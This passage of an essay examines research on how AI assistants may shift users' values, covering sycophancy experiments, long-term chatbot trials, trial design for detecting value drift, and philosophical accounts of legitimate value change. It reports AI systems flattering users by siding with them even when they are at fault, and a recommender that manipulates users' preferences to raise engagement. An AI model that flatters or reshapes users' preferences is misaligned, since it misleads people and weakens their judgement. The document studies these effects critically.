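An assistant can take the user's side even when its developers haven't told it to. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They chose posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models supported the poster in 51% of cases on average.

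They then tested the effects of such support in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The researchers had designed the sycophantic chatbot's behaviour, but it supported users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the result is evidence about ordinary assistants.

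After the live chat, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two imagined disputes, where people felt 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects, though they are still notable for one conversation. It made no difference whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or whether people believed it came from a human.

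Ibrahim and colleagues found a different result in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, those who had used a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used a neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other side. The two studies asked about different things, and people can feel better about their own conduct without thinking worse of someone else's. The comparisons also differed, since the imagined disputes compared a supportive reply with one that agreed with the Reddit community that the participant was at fault. Some of the difference there may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, in which case flattery alone has a smaller effect.

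A study of a single conversation can't establish a lasting change, so trials that run for weeks matter more. The one closest to everyday use is reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Working with OpenAI, the researchers had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to talk to about personal matters.

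| Trial | Length and size | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 4 weeks, 981 people | Share choosing AI for personal matters rose from 25% to 32%, and share choosing a human fell from 82% to 77% | Preferences of people who discussed only impersonal topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 2,028 people | With relationship-seeking AI, people saw it more as a friend (14 points out of 100) and believed more strongly that AI is conscious (5 points) | Emotional and social health |
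| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 1,364 people | With sycophantic AI, people were less satisfied with social contact and more inclined to ask AI for advice | Intellectual humility, self-image and time spent with others |

In the trial by Shi and colleagues, the changes depended on what people talked about. The share choosing AI for personal matters rose by 12 points among those who discussed personal topics and by nearly 10 among those who chose their own topics. This suggests that the personal conversations caused the change, rather than simply getting used to ChatGPT.

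That trial also has weaknesses. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. Before the trial began, 32% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20% of the impersonal group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but it is large for groups that should have been alike. They also asked participants whom they would choose to talk to, without observing whom they actually talked to.

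The trial by Kirk and colleagues found a change in people's beliefs about AI consciousness after four weeks of repeated exposure, which a test based on one session would have missed. In a companion study, 1,506 people had only one conversation with the AI. A month later, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were not significantly more likely than the others to believe that AI is conscious. Whether AI is conscious is a factual question, but what people believe about it affects whose interests they think they should consider, so a shift in that belief could lead to new moral norms about how to treat machines.

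No row of the table reports a change in a moral value. The closest outcome is intellectual humility, roughly a willingness to accept that one might be wrong, and sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on it. Researchers have mostly designed long trials to answer questions about wellbeing and social life. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reported the main results of the same ChatGPT trial, measured psychosocial outcomes such as problematic use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) covered three weeks and focused on social effects and how human the chatbot seemed. It surveyed people again four weeks later, and 133 of the 155 who had completed the study replied. Adding a few moral questions to a follow-up like that would take little extra work.

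There is some evidence that AI changes whom people want to talk to, but no one has tested whether it changes what they think friends owe each other.

### The norms of a community

The studies above, like the trial in which people gave up AI assistants, compared individuals, so they could miss a change in a shared norm. If a participant began to think that slow replies were rude, their friends might have talked them out of it, but friends who had all been using the same chatbot might have confirmed one another's new view.

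The most relevant evidence so far concerns what people appear to think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political propositions, and Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek wrote paragraphs expressing them. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraphs until they reflected what the participants thought, but participants changed only 23% of them, and most of those changes were minor. Nobody had instructed these commercial models to favour a side.

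People learn norms partly from what others seem to approve of. If many posts and messages carry an assistant's phrasing and emphasis, readers may get a false impression of what their community believes and adjust to it. That could change a norm even if the assistant never changed its users' private views. Each step is plausible, but the experiments have not tracked the process through to a changed norm.

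One also cannot estimate the effect on a community by multiplying the effect on an individual by the number of users. The result would be too high if people use assistants that push in different directions or if friends correct one another, and too low if people who change their minds persuade others. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, told Science News that AI's influence on what people think is "the subtlest of manipulations". According to the article, a biased model with many users could sway a whole population. That concern is reasonable, but the experiments measured individual writers.

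A trial that assigned whole friendship groups, schools or workplaces to different assistants would also need to ask people both whether they think a late reply is wrong and whether they expect their friends to think so. Surveys of individual opinion usually leave out the second question. A norm can begin to change when those expectations do, even while most people's private opinions stay the same.

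## Could a developer detect value drift in tests before release?

Nobody has yet run the trial that would settle the question about friendship, but a developer could. The developer would give an unreleased assistant to many people, let them use it as they liked for several months, and ask them before and after what they value and what they think friends owe each other. The trial would probably detect a large change in individual users. Detecting a small change would take thousands of participants, and the trial would miss a change that happens only when a whole community uses the product.

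### The closest existing trial

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly, which the longer chatbot trials had not done. Their 200 American participants read three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. After writing advice on each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

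People who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, mainly self-enhancement, relative to social ones than the readers did (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, so this was not a lasting change in values. It is unknown whether the effect would build up with daily use.

A developer who tested people only right after a chat could easily mistake a passing effect for drift. One who compared a new model only with a rival's could miss a real effect. All three models moved people, but by about the same amount, so comparing them would have shown no difference. User ratings wouldn't have helped either, since seven ratings of the assistant together explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people moved, which could easily be chance. In the DeepMind model, too, an assistant could hold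 people back while understanding them no less well.

### Designing a longer one

A developer could start with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Rahman and colleagues used. It contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values, and respondents rate how much each person is like them from 1 to 6. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating to see which values matter more to them than others. If someone's average is 4.5 and they rate achievement at 5, achievement scores +0.5.

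This correction can mislead. Concern for others appeared to fall after the chats because people had raised their other ratings, but its uncorrected scores had barely changed. A developer should report both corrected and uncorrected scores. Rahman and colleagues also split the questionnaire into three forms of 19 questions, so that nobody had to answer the same question twice. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores on the short forms correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with those on the whole questionnaire, which makes repeated measurement practical.

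The questionnaire is too general to pick up a norm about reply times. For an AI companion, the developer should add vignettes about late replies and about other duties of friendship that the companion has little reason to discuss. Participants should say what they think of each case and what they expect their friends to think. They should also describe in their own words what "being there" for a friend means, because their ratings would not show a change in how they interpret it. The developer has to name one or two main measures in advance, because testing twenty measures at a 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

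The developer would need to randomly assign participants to use the new assistant, the version already on the market, or no AI assistant at all. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the new version is worse than the old one, and comparing each with the third would show whether both versions change people.

The first two groups should choose their own topics, since the trial is about ordinary use. The researchers will still want to know whether friendship ever came up. A developer could follow the example of *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which waited until the end to ask participants to share their chats, because people who expect someone to read a conversation may talk differently.

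A reasonable test would have participants use the AI for six months, answering a questionnaire every month and a final one a month after everyone has stopped using it. No questionnaire should directly follow a conversation. The final one matters most because it distinguishes lasting changes from temporary ones.

The developer should also write down beforehand what would count as a warning. One workable rule is an estimated difference of at least d = 0.1 in the final questionnaire, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The 0.1 threshold is a judgement. A warning would call for investigation rather than automatically block the release. An all-clear should require a confidence interval that excludes any shift of 0.1 or more. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small trial nearly always produces one when the true effect is small.

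### How many people it would take

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of size d, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because d is squared, detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many people.

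| Shift (d) | People per group | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | Upper end of the temporary shift after a ten-minute chat |
| 0.2 | 393 | Difference in social satisfaction after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | The warning level suggested above |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | Too small to notice in any one person |

A trial with 393 people per group would detect a true shift of 0.05 only about 11% of the time.

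A shift that small can still matter across a population. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 standard deviations, about 2.6% are above that same threshold. If the score measured how readily people drop a friend who disappoints them, about 280,000 more people among 100 million users would have extreme scores, and many of their friends would notice.

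The numbers in the table are for people who finish the trial. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, only 39% of those who enrolled remained in the analysis. At that rate, a developer would have to enrol about 16,000 people per group to end up with 6,280. Adjusting for each person's score before the trial reduces the number needed. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the adjustment multiplies that number by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. After accounting for both dropout and earlier scores, the developer would need to enrol about 8,300 people per group.

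An assistant that adapts to its users could also make their values diverge without changing the average. To detect a 5% change in the spread of scores, the trial would need about 3,300 people per group. Rahman and colleagues warn that a trial large enough to detect a change in the average can miss a change in spread.

A large company could do all of this. Paying 18,840 people (three groups of 6,280) $15 an hour for four hours of questionnaires would cost about $1.1 million. Persuading a third of them to give up AI for six months would be harder and probably more expensive.

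### What the trial would miss

A trial of individuals could miss a change in shared norms, because most of the participants' friends wouldn't have the new assistant. A developer could assign whole workplaces to each group instead. People in one workplace tend to resemble each other, so each additional colleague adds less information. The required number of participants grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, where m is the number of participants per workplace and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between workplaces. With 200 people in each workplace and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 5. Detecting a shift of 0.2 would then take ten workplaces per group, and detecting a shift of 0.05 would take 157. Even this trial would capture only norms that can form among colleagues, and would miss changes that depend on newspapers, schools or courts adapting to the technology.

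A trial before release would also miss slow changes, because they would still be very small when it ended. Suppose an assistant moves people by 0.02 standard deviations a year. The shift would reach 0.2 after ten years, which is easy to detect, but after three months it would be only 0.005, and a trial would need about 628,000 people per group to find it. A trial could detect such a drift early only if the effect appeared much faster in heavy users, and heavy users may differ from everyone else.

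A comparison group without AI is also becoming harder to find. So many adults already use AI for companionship that much of the group would be former users, and some would use AI during the trial anyway. If 40% of the group used another assistant that had the same effect, a true shift of 0.2 standard deviations would be measured as 0.12, and the trial would need about 1,090 people per group instead of 393. Those who did abstain would still read messages that their friends had written with AI. People who have never used AI will become too unusual to represent anyone else, so researchers who want a baseline record of values have to collect it before a product spreads.

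### Simulated people

A developer could avoid the wait by using language models to simulate users or survey respondents. Thousands of them can each hold a year's worth of conversations with a new assistant in a few days, and the developer can then give the simulated people the values questionnaire.

Simulated people may not change the way real people do over months of use, because their answers change according to patterns in the model's training data or rules a programmer wrote. Models have predicted the results of some social-science experiments well, but success with familiar kinds of experiments is weak evidence that they can predict the effects of a new product.

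Simulated users are more useful for studying the assistant than for studying people. A developer could have ten thousand of them complain about a friend's late reply and count how often the assistant calls the friend neglectful. The count would show which way the assistant pushes users, and the developer could repeat the test for every version. Only a trial with people can show how far real users would move in response.

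### Predicting shifts from past behaviour

Developers of recommender systems could also use records of what real users chose under earlier versions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed using such records to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences.

The developer first trains a model on users' past choices. The model estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict which item the user will pick from the next list. The developer then runs the model forward with the new recommender. The recommender offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, the choice is added to the user's history, and the model updates its estimate of their preferences. Repeating this many times produces a forecast for the whole population.

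Carroll and colleagues then ask whether the predicted shift is a cause for concern. Since it is hard to define a bad shift, they define a few "safe" ones and flag whatever strays far from them. One safe path is for preferences to stay as they were. Another is the path preferences would take if the recommender showed items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The researchers estimate how much a person with those safe preferences would have valued what the new system led them to choose.

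In a simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. It achieved this by changing what users liked. Judged by users' original preferences, its content scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-term recommender. A version that the researchers penalised for straying from safe paths scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by the original preferences.

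Those figures relied on perfect knowledge of how the simulated users worked. A real developer would have only the trained model, which made the long-term recommender look better than it was. Judged by users' original preferences, the recommender's content scored 1.28 under the trained model instead of −0.08. The trained model still ranked the penalised version above the unpenalised one. The method may therefore be good enough to choose between two designs, but a developer who used it to check a design against a fixed safety limit could pass one that should fail.

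Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users with ten-step histories. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulating users. The method would be harder to apply to chatbots because it requires a known rule connecting preferences to choices from a list, and a conversation has no such list. The method also measures people's current choices, which can change while their values stay the same.

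### Releasing in stages

A developer can also release a product to some people first and study them before the rest get it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act, includes staged access among its examples of safety measures, such as limiting access to vetted users and expanding it gradually as monitoring results come in.

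Vetted users are a poor sample for measuring value drift, because the developer has picked them for being trustworthy. It would be much better to release the companion in twenty towns chosen at random from forty similar ones, and to survey all forty before the release and every few months afterwards. Since many people in a town would get the companion together, comparing the two groups of towns could reveal a change in shared norms, much as the spread of cable television did in India.

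Unlike a laboratory trial, this arrangement could change what people in twenty towns expect of friends before anyone detects the effect, and the case of the plough suggests that withdrawing the companion may not undo it. The comparison also works only while the other twenty towns go without companions. If rivals already sell them there, a company has little reason to wait a year, and the rivals' products would also make the result harder to interpret.

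### Monitoring after release

Once everyone has access, the developer can only watch for changes and try to explain them. If a norm moves by one percentage point a year, an annual survey of 1,500 people would take four years to show it, because the margin of error is about 3.5 points. With 10,000 people in each round, the margin falls to about 1.4 points and the survey would show the change after two years, which is still long after release.

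Surveys are weaker at identifying causes. Suppose the share of companion users who call a day's silence rude rises by three points, while the share among non-users rises by one. The companion may account for the two-point difference if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. But people who choose a companion may already have been losing patience with their friends, in which case the difference overstates the companion's effect. Users may also pass their new expectations on to non-users, which would make the difference understate it. Following the same people from before they start using a companion would help with the first problem but not the second.

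Text is available much sooner. A researcher can count words such as "loyalty" or "neglect" every day in public posts, or in messages to a chatbot if the developer allows it. But a rise in these words could reflect the assistant's vocabulary while its users' values stayed the same. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the overlap in content words between the advice people wrote and their own chat was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than with someone else's chat about the same dilemma, yet this borrowing didn't explain whose values had moved.

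Word counts would also miss changes in what a word means. Tracking which words appear together would be more informative, for example whether people increasingly write "neglect" near "late reply". Even then, a change in who posts or what they post about could produce the same pattern.

Developers can also examine users' conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), the company's summary of the study by Sharma and colleagues, reports that the potential for AI to undermine people's judgement appears to be increasing. Monitoring should find trends like this, but explaining them is harder because the users and their questions change over time along with the model. Conversations also don't show what a user believes a month after they end.

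### What developers and regulators check now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, political even-handedness, election integrity and whether the model misleads users. These subjects are close to users' values, but such tests usually score the model's replies. In one wellbeing test, Anthropic had newer models take over conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The result is useful, but it doesn't show what happened to the people who had those conversations.

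The test closest to measuring whether a model changes people's minds is about deliberate manipulation. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test had become too easy to measure further progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports another simulated influence operation. Such tests measure how well a model can help someone manipulate people, but value drift may come from an assistant that nobody is misusing.

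The contents list of the Fable 5.1 document has no heading about lasting changes in users' values. It does include a chapter on the model's own welfare, with a section on its preferences over "tasks, circumstances, and values", and Anthropic interviewed the model repeatedly to see whether its answers were consistent. Similar interviews with users would partly measure drift. Anthropic's documents can't represent the whole industry, and OpenAI did work with the researchers who ran the four-week ChatGPT trial. But those researchers studied whom people would rather talk to, and they used a product already on the market.

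The EU code also concentrates on manipulation. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. An AI companion that gradually makes people less patient, without anyone intending it, doesn't fit this definition well.

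Signatories must also look for other risks, including risks to public mental health, democratic processes and "society as a whole". Value drift has some of the features they must consider under the code, since it grows with the number of users and may be hard to reverse. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A cheap, older chatbot might alter friendship just as much, so a developer could reasonably conclude that drift falls outside the code. The code's suggested methods include surveys of how models affect people and support for outside research on a model's effects. A signatory could measure value drift under these provisions, but they don't specifically require it.

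Time is also an obstacle. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough for a four-week trial with no follow-up, but not for six months of use. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, and by 11 November *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was already reviewing the tests of the next version. At that pace, a six-month trial of any model would end after the company had replaced it. It would make more sense to test features that carry over between versions, such as long-term memory or a warm manner, and to repeat the trial when one of them changes substantially.

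Developers already run some tests with people. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 partly by having participants use it on difficult scientific tasks, one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Most participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. Each exercise had 16 participants, so adding a values questionnaire would reveal only a very large shift.

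## When is an AI-induced change in values legitimate?

Suppose a large trial finds that users of a new assistant have become less suspicious of foreigners and less patient with their friends, each by 0.1 standard deviations. A warning system that flagged every change would report both, although most people would welcome the first. To treat the two changes differently, a developer needs an account of what makes a change in values objectionable.

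Nora Ammann, who also described the risk from performative predictors, proposes judging a change in values by how it came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* briefly makes the same argument: human values can change, legitimately or not, and AI systems increasingly influence them, so developers should make sure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

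In Ammann's main example, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that his friend hears something in jazz that he is missing, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the problem in Elsa's case must be how she acquired it. Ammann points out that Daniel, unlike Elsa, directed the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz through a recommender system. Ammann considers this case ambiguous because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz, and the feed may have made it harder to stop.

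Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate and still pass bad laws. In the same way, a legitimate change in values can be for the worse and an illegitimate one for the better. If pressing a button would make everyone in the world peaceful, Ammann's criteria forbid pressing it unless people can back out. Ammann accepts this drawback because abandoning the criteria could lead to something much worse.

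The second criterion should be somewhat less strict, though. Read strictly, it would count against having a child, which changes people's values and can't be undone. A reader of Ammann's argument compared such changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous.

### How AI could block legitimate change

Ammann's second worry relies on "value collapse", an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. What people value directs their attention, and an explicit measure of a value narrows that attention to whatever the measure covers. For example, when a school that cares about learning introduces grade averages, teachers and pupils start watching the averages. Wisdom and curiosity don't affect the averages, so people are less likely to notice when these are missing, which they would need to do to correct the measure. The school ends up caring about grades, and its broader idea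 of learning fades.

AI could strengthen this effect by pursuing explicit values more thoroughly than people do. Someone who reads job applications may come across an odd one and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing, but software that ranks applicants by the firm's existing criteria will pass over that application. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on a user's known tastes makes the user less likely to discover new ones.

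Ammann doesn't oppose measurement, since grades let people compare pupils across subjects, and other practices might offset the narrowing. But tests for value drift carry the same danger. If a company trained its assistant to keep users' scores on a values questionnaire steady, it would be holding users to 57 descriptions that somebody wrote in advance.

### Three test cases

Suppose Karl believes people from a neighbouring country are dishonest, and asks a chatbot why they commit so many crimes. The chatbot shows him crime figures that don't support his claim, and asks how he would feel if someone judged him that way. He argues with it for a few weeks and then drops the belief. Karl never aimed to become less prejudiced, so in that respect he resembles Finley more than Daniel. Yet few people would object to the change, because he could check the figures and reject the argument. Self-determination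 therefore can't require that a person set out to change.

If the developer had secretly told the chatbot to convert Karl, he would have misjudged what kind of conversation he was having. By Ammann's criteria, the change would then be less legitimate, even though he ended up with a better view. The supposedly neutral coach in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* also favored one side.

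Lena manages a team and complains to her assistant most evenings that her older colleagues are slow. The assistant agrees and praises her insight, and after six months she thinks older people are a burden. She chose every topic and could have closed the app at any time, so her case appears to satisfy both criteria better than Karl's. But people can correct themselves only if they see signs that they are going wrong, and flattery removes those signs.

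A developer can test for this by swapping the opinion. If the assistant would also have agreed with Lena had she complained that her *younger* colleagues were careless, its agreement was no evidence about her colleagues, and she became prejudiced for no reason. Karl's chatbot, by contrast, would have given a different answer if the crime figures had been different. Whether a process responds to reasons in this way seems to matter at least as much as whether the user chose it. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, so this requirement can be added to it.

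Sharma and colleagues use a related standard, under which a value judgement is distorted if it is untrue to the person's own values. In their example, an assistant pressures someone who cares about a forest into putting economic needs first, without the person realising it. Pressure in the opposite direction would be just as bad. This standard works well for a single conversation but less well after six months, when Lena's low opinion of her older colleagues may fit her values perfectly because her values have changed too.

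In the third case, values change without anyone being persuaded. People in a town write letters to bereaved neighbours. AI assistants then start to produce better letters in seconds, the letters come to mean less, and people gradually stop sending them. Twenty years later, hardly anyone thinks people ought to write to a bereaved neighbour. Everyone acted freely, and anyone could have kept writing by hand, but one person can't preserve a norm because it depends on what others expect. For shared norms, the group as a whole must be able to correct course. The townspeople would need to notice that the custom was disappearing and have some way to discuss whether to keep it.

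It isn't necessarily bad for a norm to fade in this way. Few people miss duelling, which died out among European aristocrats partly because of new weapons, according to work cited in *Not a Good Fix* (Klenk and van de Poel, 2023). Losing a skill can be harmless too. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. They make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. Writing to a bereaved neighbour may be one of these skills, since searching for the words makes the writer think about what the neighbour has lost. If so, the town's residents have lost part of their ability to judge whether the custom mattered.

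### The problem of standards

After a town's values change, the townspeople might say that nothing of value had disappeared, while their grandparents would have said that something had. Each generation judges by its own values, so both can approve of the values they hold.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises the same difficulty for individuals. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. His followers praise the life, and a friend who accepted is sure you would be happy too, but says you have to become a vampire to understand its value. Their testimony is suspect because the bite may have changed what they want. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they care about at a deep level. Her main real-life example is becoming a parent.

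If some uses of AI are transformative, people can't give fully informed consent to them. A consent form could describe how an AI companion works but not what it would be like to prefer its company. But people may know more beforehand than this suggests. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) argues that people can decide rationally about parenthood by relying on what others tell them about its value. Testimony about AI companions is weaker evidence if most of it comes from people who have grown attached to theirs.

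One response is to give every version of the person a say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves into a weighted total. In a simplified, invented example, Ana now rates life without an AI companion at 7 out of 10 and life with one at 3. If she gets one, her later self will rate that life at 8. If she doesn't, she will go on rating her life at 7. With a weight of *w* for her present self and 1 − *w* for her later self, the totals are

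with a companion: 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

without one: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Getting the companion scores higher only if *w* is below 0.2. But suppose the company redesigns the product to change her more thoroughly, and her later self rates life with it at 10. The total becomes 10 − 7w, and getting the companion scores higher whenever *w* is below about 0.43. Ana's present objections are as strong as before, but they now count for less because the product is better at removing them. Any method that counts later approval has this weakness unless it also takes into account how the approval came about. Decision theory doesn't provide that check because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Paul has other objections to Pettigrew's approach, including that it assumes the scores of such different selves are comparable.

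Another response is to proceed in small, reversible steps, as a couple might by living together before marrying. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit considered this a reasonable way to approach big decisions. This approach gives some support to Ammann's emphasis on correcting course, but it protects people less well against gradual change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a couple in love can become different people over decades, even though no single coffee or dinner transforms them. An AI companion could change someone in the same way, through conversations that are each easy to end.

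### What metaethics adds

Whether anyone can settle the dispute between "before" and "after" depends partly on what moral judgements are. *Three Metaphors Toward a Conception of Moral Change* (Hämäläinen, 2017) finds that philosophers have developed little theory about the moments when morality changes and what they imply for moral objectivity. The main positions on what moral judgements are lead to different answers. Suppose that by 2035 most people think a friend who takes a day to answer a distressed message has done something wrong.

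*Moral realists* hold that some moral judgements are true whatever people think of them. On this view, the people of 2035 may have discovered something about friendship or made a mistake, and we can't tell which from a poll. A third possibility is that the values themselves have changed, which Klenk and van de Poel distinguish from a change in convictions about values. Their example is the Junkers G.38, which was an excellent passenger plane in the 1930s but is a poor one by today's standards, so the experts who praised it then weren't wrong. Likewise, if life in 2035 makes a day's silence more damaging than it is now, both generations could be right about their own time.

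Reinterpretation causes a further problem for realists. If people in 2035 apply the word "friend" by different rules, they may mean something else by it, and they would then be talking past people today rather than disagreeing with them. Klenk and van de Poel consider whether constitutivism could help. On the version they examine, a thing's nature sets the standard for a good one, so the nature of a toaster determines what makes a good toaster. They conclude that this view explains away disagreement and can at best account for new values, but not for continuous change in an existing one.

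*Relativists* hold that a moral judgement is right or wrong only relative to some standpoint. On this view, the new norm is a loss by the standards of 2026 and an improvement by those of 2035, and there is no further fact about which is correct. A relativist can still object to the shift from the present standpoint, and a developer who accepts this view should state whose standpoint its warnings express. Accepting that technology changes morality doesn't commit anyone to relativism, but Swierstra says that many ethicists have ignored moral change because they assume that accepting it leads to relativism.

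*Constructivists* hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable process of reasoning would produce, such as agreement among informed people on fair terms. They would ask whether the norm of 2035 came from such a process. Ammann's criteria fit this view most naturally, although somebody still has to decide what makes a process suitable.

All three positions support having a warning system examine the process by which values change. A realist can treat a good process as evidence that people have found the truth. A relativist can point out that most people object to secret manipulation, both before and after a change. The positions differ most sharply over Ammann's peace button. A realist who is certain that peace is better might press it, whereas a constructivist would say that the resulting value lacks authority because of how it was produced.

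Judging the process doesn't fully solve the problem of standards either, because ideas about what makes a process fair can also change. If people get used to letting an assistant make their moral judgements, a later generation may see nothing wrong with it and regard Ammann's emphasis on self-determination as old-fashioned. Before release, a developer can at least write down what it counts as a fair process, so that it can't quietly relax the standard afterwards.

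### Value change as a response to new problems

Van de Poel and Kudina take a pragmatist approach and instead ask whether the new value solves a problem. Following Dewey, they start from situations in which people feel something is wrong but can't yet say what. People try out their existing values as hypotheses and revise them if they don't help. If the same revision works in many cases, it becomes part of the shared value.

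For example, some early internet enthusiasts thought it should keep a record of everything. Then a teacher lost a job over an old photo with alcohol bottles, and people with long-past convictions found that employers saw those convictions first. Complaints and court cases followed, and in 2014 Europeans gained a "right to be forgotten".

On this account, Karl's change looks good because he noticed that something in his picture of the world didn't fit, and he worked out what. Lena also began with a feeling that something was wrong, but the assistant soothed it before she could find out whether the problem was her colleagues, their workload or her own management. A sycophantic assistant can therefore prevent good changes as well as cause bad ones, because it removes the discomfort that would have led someone to look for the problem.

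It can be difficult to decide when a problem has been solved. Van de Poel and Kudina accept that the values people use to judge the solution may themselves change during the inquiry. They add that success depends largely on the external world, which limits self-deception. For example, a town that stops writing to the bereaved can't shorten their grief by caring less about it. But for some problems, people's unease is most of the evidence that the problem exists, so a technology that removes the unease will appear to have solved the problem.

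### Against two simple rules

A cautious developer might treat every shift in values as a harm. Some people defend a version of this rule by arguing that we would never want to lose our deepest values, and that only our views about how to serve them should change. Ammann replies that one can always invent a deeper value that stayed constant. If someone comes to love poetry, we can say that they valued pleasure all along, but we could say something similar about any change, so it explains nothing.

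The better reply is that the rule would preserve people's mistaken values along with their sound ones. Applied in 1800, it would have counted the growing opposition to slavery as damage. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds, since they have so often been wrong about what is valuable. Swierstra adds that technology has helped extend moral concern to more beings. Once people believed they were winning their long fight against nature, they began to see it as having interests of its own. The rule also gives no guidance on questions where people have no settled values to preserve, such as whether a widow should keep talking to a chatbot that imitates her husband.

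Under the opposite rule, a shift is progress whenever the people who underwent it endorse it. This appeals to companies because endorsement is easy to measure and satisfied users tend to give it. It also respects people's right to decide what matters to them. But critics of technology have long worried about contented slaves, whose happiness makes them less likely to rebel.

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) shows that the rule fails even when the later approval is perfectly reasonable. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait. Her future gladness will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, but she doesn't love that child yet, so her future gladness gives her no reason to have the baby now. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties,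 she will be glad of that too. Later gladness is sometimes good evidence that a choice was better, as when someone expects to be glad tomorrow that they worked tonight instead of going to a film. The young mother's gladness isn't evidence of this kind because it comes from an attachment that the choice itself created.

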